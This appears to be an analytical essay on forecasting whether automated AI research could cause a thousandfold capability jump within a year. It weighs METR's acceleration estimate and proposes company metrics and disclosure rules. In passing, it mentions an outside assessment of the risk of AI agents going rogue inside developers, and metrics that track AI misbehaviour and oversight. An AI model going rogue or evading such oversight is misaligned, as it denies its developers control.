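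Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027, which is now close. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research's Greenblatt quoted this forecast and was sceptical of it. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, but no model that Epoch AI tested in November was good enough at ordinary research work to replace Epoch's staff.

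The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. In December 2025, it published a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the new one assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines "haven't changed much". By November, they all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027.

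The November shift came mostly from METR's report, which led them to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So the assumption that had lengthened their timelines looked wrong within a year.

Their earliest new date, February 2027, uses only the simulations that match the 1.7x, so it depends on a small and unusual subset of runs from a model that had just failed an important test. Extending the recent trend in a straight line has the advantage of not relying on that model's account of how automation speeds up research.

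These records are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026. They provide much less evidence about whether capabilities could grow 1,000-fold in a single year after full automation, because no forecast about that period can be checked yet.

### Shared evidence

The November forecasts are less independent than they look. Mowshowitz describes the AI Futures Project's update and Christiano's predictions as reactions to METR's report, which covers one company and leaves out much of its evidence. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of these forecasts are too high for the same reason.

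AI 2027's forecast and Davidson and Houlden's simulation also used the same survey of five AI researchers. The AI Futures Project now includes a simple model by Davidson among its methods.

Two of the AI Futures Project's other methods extrapolate from Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Tadepalli finds these estimates implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best models.

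OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off. Their answers suggest the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the best current AI rather than GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x over GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 is a useful research tool, so the speed-up compared with having no AI must be larger.

Tadepalli also suspects that extra compute for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. Under a model by Greenblatt, if that compute grew twice as much as usual, progress would be 1.24 times the usual amount without any additional help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. In that case, the acceleration could be real even if the forecasts exaggerate how much AI is speeding up its own development.

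Selection bias is harder to correct for. According to Epoch AI, many participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 were junior AI professionals. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People who expect an explosion have more reason to spend their time forecasting one. These respondents didn't overestimate everything, though. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, above the actual 81%, but underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half.

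Asking a wider group of experts reduces this problem but brings in people who have thought less about the question. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the forecasts depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a certain year, while others gave the year by which that probability would reach a certain level.

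## Observations that would support or undermine the claim

New data could settle some of this disagreement before full automation arrives. If effective compute were growing 1,000-fold in a year, several measurements inside AI companies would look different within six months.

The thresholds below assume that effective compute ordinarily grows 10x a year, with compute and software contributing equally. At that rate, it grows 3.2x in half a year, or 10x if the pace doubles. Growing 1,000x in a year requires an average of 32x per half-year. To reach that growth, software progress has to be five times as fast as usual, because compute keeps growing at its ordinary rate.

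| Observation | Ordinary pace | Doubled pace | 1,000x in a year | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, growth per half-year | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | AI companies |
| AECI, points gained per half-year | 8 | 15 | 23 | Anthropic |
| Software gain at fixed training compute, per half-year | 1.8x | 5.6x | 18x | AI companies |
| Labour uplift, if labour and chips matter equally | 1x | 9x | 25x | AI companies |
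| Share of research AI does without human steering | near 0% | 58–89% | 71–96% | AI companies |
| Rate of improvement on newly written tasks, relative to the earlier rate | 1x | 2x | 3x | METR, Epoch AI |
| Pace across all leading developers | 1x | 2x | 3x | Outside evaluators |

These thresholds depend on the baseline. If the ordinary rate is 45x a year, a thousandfold year requires only about 1.8 years of ordinary progress in one year, and METR's estimate of 1.9 at Anthropic already exceeds that.

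### The pace over successive half-years

Effective compute would grow 1,000-fold over the next year if it started at double the earlier pace and sped up by about 30% each half-year. The pace would rise from 2 times the earlier pace to 2.6 times in the first half-year and 3.4 times in the second, averaging 3 times over the year. AECI would gain about 20 points in the first half-year and 26 in the second. If the pace stayed at 2 times, AECI would gain about 15 points in each half-year. If the speed-up were temporary, the gains would fall back towards 8 points per half-year.

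After six months, the accelerating path would be only 5 points ahead of the steady one. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, so one unusually good model or one late release could produce a gap of that size without any acceleration, or hide a real one. After a year, the gap would be 15 points, which is much harder to attribute to a single model.

The choice of dates can also mislead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's estimates of its own trend around the release of Mythos Preview. If the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it begins ten weeks later with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The second figure is well above what the thousandfold test requires, but it depends on a jump that took two months. Evaluators should therefore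 choose the half-years before they see the scores.

### One doubled year

Suppose a company's score rises by 30 points in a year, twice the usual 15. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Gain by midyear | Gain by year-end | Effective compute the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump of 15 points on the ordinary trend | 8 or 23, depending on when it came | 30 | 10x |
| Lasting doubling of the pace | 15 | 30 | 100x |
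| Pace rising by half every six months | 12 | 30 | about 30,000x |

A lasting doubling and a compounding acceleration differ by only 3 points at midyear, but their implied growth rates for the next year differ by a factor of 300.

AI progress has sped up before without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The same change appears six months later in METR's time horizons, as a 40% acceleration. Anthropic's scores then rose in a roughly straight line for well over a year, until Mythos Preview.

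The current acceleration may be different because developers could introduce reasoning models only once, whereas the AI systems that METR credits with most of the current acceleration could keep getting better at research. A constant pace of progress wouldn't show that these systems had stopped improving because, as Cotra argues, labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at a faster rate.

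### Updating a probability

How far an observation should change a forecast depends on how much likelier it is if the forecast is right. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if it is false)

This example uses invented numbers. A forecaster gives a thousandfold year a 30% chance. The pace rises for two half-years in a row in 80% of cases where a thousandfold year follows, and in 20% of cases where it doesn't. Out of 100 cases, 30 lead to a thousandfold year, and 24 of those show the rising pace. Of the other 70, 14 show it. If the forecaster sees the pace rise, the probability becomes 24 / (24 + 14), or about 63%. If the pace doesn't rise, the probability falls to 6 / (6 + 56), or about 10%.

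A single doubled year should change the estimate much less. If it happens in 60% of the cases where a thousandfold year is coming and 50% of the others, the probability of a thousandfold year rises only from 30% to 34%.

Another observation that is also four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the probability from 63% to 87%, but only if it were independent of the earlier evidence. Rising scores on AECI and on Epoch AI's index mostly reflect the same models, so counting them as separate evidence would overstate the case for the claim.

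### Software gains at fixed training compute

Davidson's retraining test runs new methods on the old amount of compute to show whether software alone is improving fast enough. For capabilities to grow 1,000-fold in a year, the test would have to show about an 18-fold gain every six months. If overall progress were fast but the gain on this test stayed near 1.8x, larger training runs would be causing the acceleration, and the supply of chips would soon limit it.

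Davidson mentions rumours of efficiency gains of 10x a year and guesses that companies calculate them at the newer, larger scale. Even if the whole gain held at fixed compute, it would be 3.2x per half-year, which is twice the ordinary software pace but well short of five times that pace.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. One is the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, which they consider moderately to highly feasible to measure. Percentages are a poor unit for this question because they make large differences look small. Software reduces the compute requirement by 68% a year at the ordinary pace, 97% at a doubled overall pace, and 99.7% in a year of 1,000-fold growth. Companies should instead publish the factor by which the requirement fell.

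Progress measured at a fixed score also includes catch-up progress, so companies would have to exclude distilled models or report them separately. A backlog like OpenAI's can also mislead, because the next training run won't show the same gain.

### More labour on the same chips

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. If they are right, software progress should barely speed up when AI makes researchers more productive but compute for experiments does not grow.

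Published guesses about the strength of this response differ widely. In Redwood Research's post on Mythos, Greenblatt guesses that speeding up researchers' work 5x would double overall progress, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about 8x. Anthropic had written that doubling progress would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, which Greenblatt takes to mean about 40x. If software supplies half of ordinary progress and each doubling of uplift always has the same proportional effect, these guesses imply:

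| Uplift that doubles overall progress | Uplift needed for 1,000x a year | Rise in software progress per doubling of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 11x | 61% |
| 8x | 21x | 44% |
| 40x | about 220x | 23% |

METR's later estimate is some evidence that Anthropic's figure is too high. If doubling the pace of progress took a 40x uplift, the 12x uplift that staff informally report would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. That would account for a little over half of the acceleration METR found, but METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of it.

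A company could directly test how software progress responds to AI labour by giving some teams more of it while keeping their chips for experiments constant. If software progress rose by about 40% with each doubling of uplift, a 25-fold uplift could be enough for 1,000-fold growth in a year. At only 10% per doubling, the required uplift would exceed 100,000-fold, which would make chips the limit.

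Without such an experiment, the comparison can easily make AI labour look more useful than it is, because companies have good reason to give their most productive teams more chips. Counting experiments doesn't solve this problem, because AI can run many that teach researchers nothing.

The necessary data include the split of a company's research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want companies to report this split because better estimates of r depend on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes two related metrics, the distribution of compute across research activities and the share of research spending that goes on compute. The second is a weak signal by itself because that share also rises when a company trains larger models.

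### Research without human steering

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the labour uplift would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35x.

A 25-fold uplift would require people's share of the work to fall to 4% if extra work on one task cannot make up for less on another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution between tasks, it would have to fall only to about 29%. AI's share would therefore be 71–96%, the range given in the table of tests. The same calculation for a doubled pace gives 58–89%, far above Anthropic's figure of 26%. Either AI helps a great deal with work that people still direct, or it has contributed less to the doubled pace than METR thinks.

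A low share is therefore only weak evidence against a thousandfold year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a similar point, objecting that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A share close to 100% would show that full automation had nearly arrived, but not how fast progress would be afterwards.

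A company can also raise the share without changing much, by letting AI do many small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Three of the proposed metrics are harder to inflate this way: how researchers spend their time, as tracked by software; how far AI takes part in important decisions, such as which training runs to start, as reported by staff; and which actions AI may take without approval. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so if AI took over those decisions well before then, that would be strong evidence of unexpectedly fast automation.

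### Tasks without an answer key

If a thousandfold gain is general, models should also improve about three times as fast as usual at work that a computer can't easily score. More modest progress could produce large gains in code and mathematics but much smaller ones elsewhere.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

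These results show that models are weak at such work now, but not how quickly they are improving. A model can get much better at designing evaluations before it produces one that METR would use. To measure the rate of improvement, evaluators need to grade more finely and run older models on the same new tasks. Developers could not have trained any of those models for tasks that did not yet exist, so the comparison would also show how much of the gain on familiar benchmarks comes from training for those benchmarks.

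Tests can make progress look slower than it is once models score close to the maximum. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's full report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated in this way. Flat scores on such tests are therefore not evidence against 1,000-fold growth in a year.

New tests can overstate progress because evaluators tend to choose tasks that current models fail, which leaves unusual room for improvement. Grades for open-ended work also depend on the graders' taste, so evaluators should hide which model produced each answer and include human work in the comparison.

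### Agreement across companies

METR's ratio for all developers is 1.4, less than half of what 1,000-fold growth in a year would require. This doesn't rule out such growth at a single company, which could pull ahead by automating its research first. But similar acceleration at several companies would be hard to explain by OpenAI's backlog of pretraining work or by Anthropic catching up.

AI progress could speed up at every company at once for reasons other than automated research, such as a new generation of chips that reached them all at about the same time. Evaluators would have to check training compute before attributing the speedup to AI systems doing research.

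They would also need comparable access to each company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so four competitors have already agreed to let one outside group assess them. It assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, and nobody has published an equivalent assessment of the companies' pace of progress.

### What companies disclose

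OpenAI publishes the widest range of data. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers how much its staff use AI agents, how that use compares with labour costs, and how researchers spend their time. OpenAI also reports lines of code, the number of experiments and its own version of the Epoch index. Naam says OpenAI has set the standard for transparency, that Google appears to be following, and that Anthropic should publish comparable data.

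Anthropic's disclosures are more directly about acceleration but contain less that outsiders can check. The company publishes long risk reports, and according to Cotra, it stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below two, but Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

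Ten of the 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* are relevant to the thousandfold claim. The most useful are compute efficiency, researchers' time and the distribution of compute. The others are test scores, comparisons of AI with human teams, staff surveys, headcount, the share of spending on compute, AI's part in important decisions, and permission lists. The remaining four metrics measure misbehaviour by AI systems and how well people catch their errors. They matter for safety but provide little evidence about the pace of progress.

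Chan and colleagues think that companies could fairly easily report headcount, compute use and spending, and that outsiders could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. None of the 14 metrics quite measures the gain from new methods at an unchanged training budget, which is the measurement Davidson wants.

The law does not yet fill these gaps. The later paper on an intelligence explosion finds that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify which indicators companies must report. It proposes standardized reports to governments and outside auditors, and possibly auditors who work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at power plants.

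### The effect of redaction

METR saw far more at Anthropic than any company publishes, including data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and unreleased models' scores. Lorica notes, however, that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

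Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge it. Suppose the rising pace in the probability example came from a redacted report, and a reader thinks there is an even chance that some unrelated factor would produce the finding 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The finding would then appear in 50% of the cases without a thousandfold year, instead of 20%, and would raise the probability of such a year from 30% to only 41%, instead of 63%.

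Redaction was a much smaller problem in METR's four-company report, which stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Evidence about acceleration is harder to release because it includes the training methods and compute figures that competitors most want. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests a less confrontational approach, in which companies would report sensitive figures confidentially and governments might publish industry-wide totals. These totals would protect trade secrets, but they could also obscure a 1,000-fold gain in one year at a single company if the others progressed at an ordinary pace.
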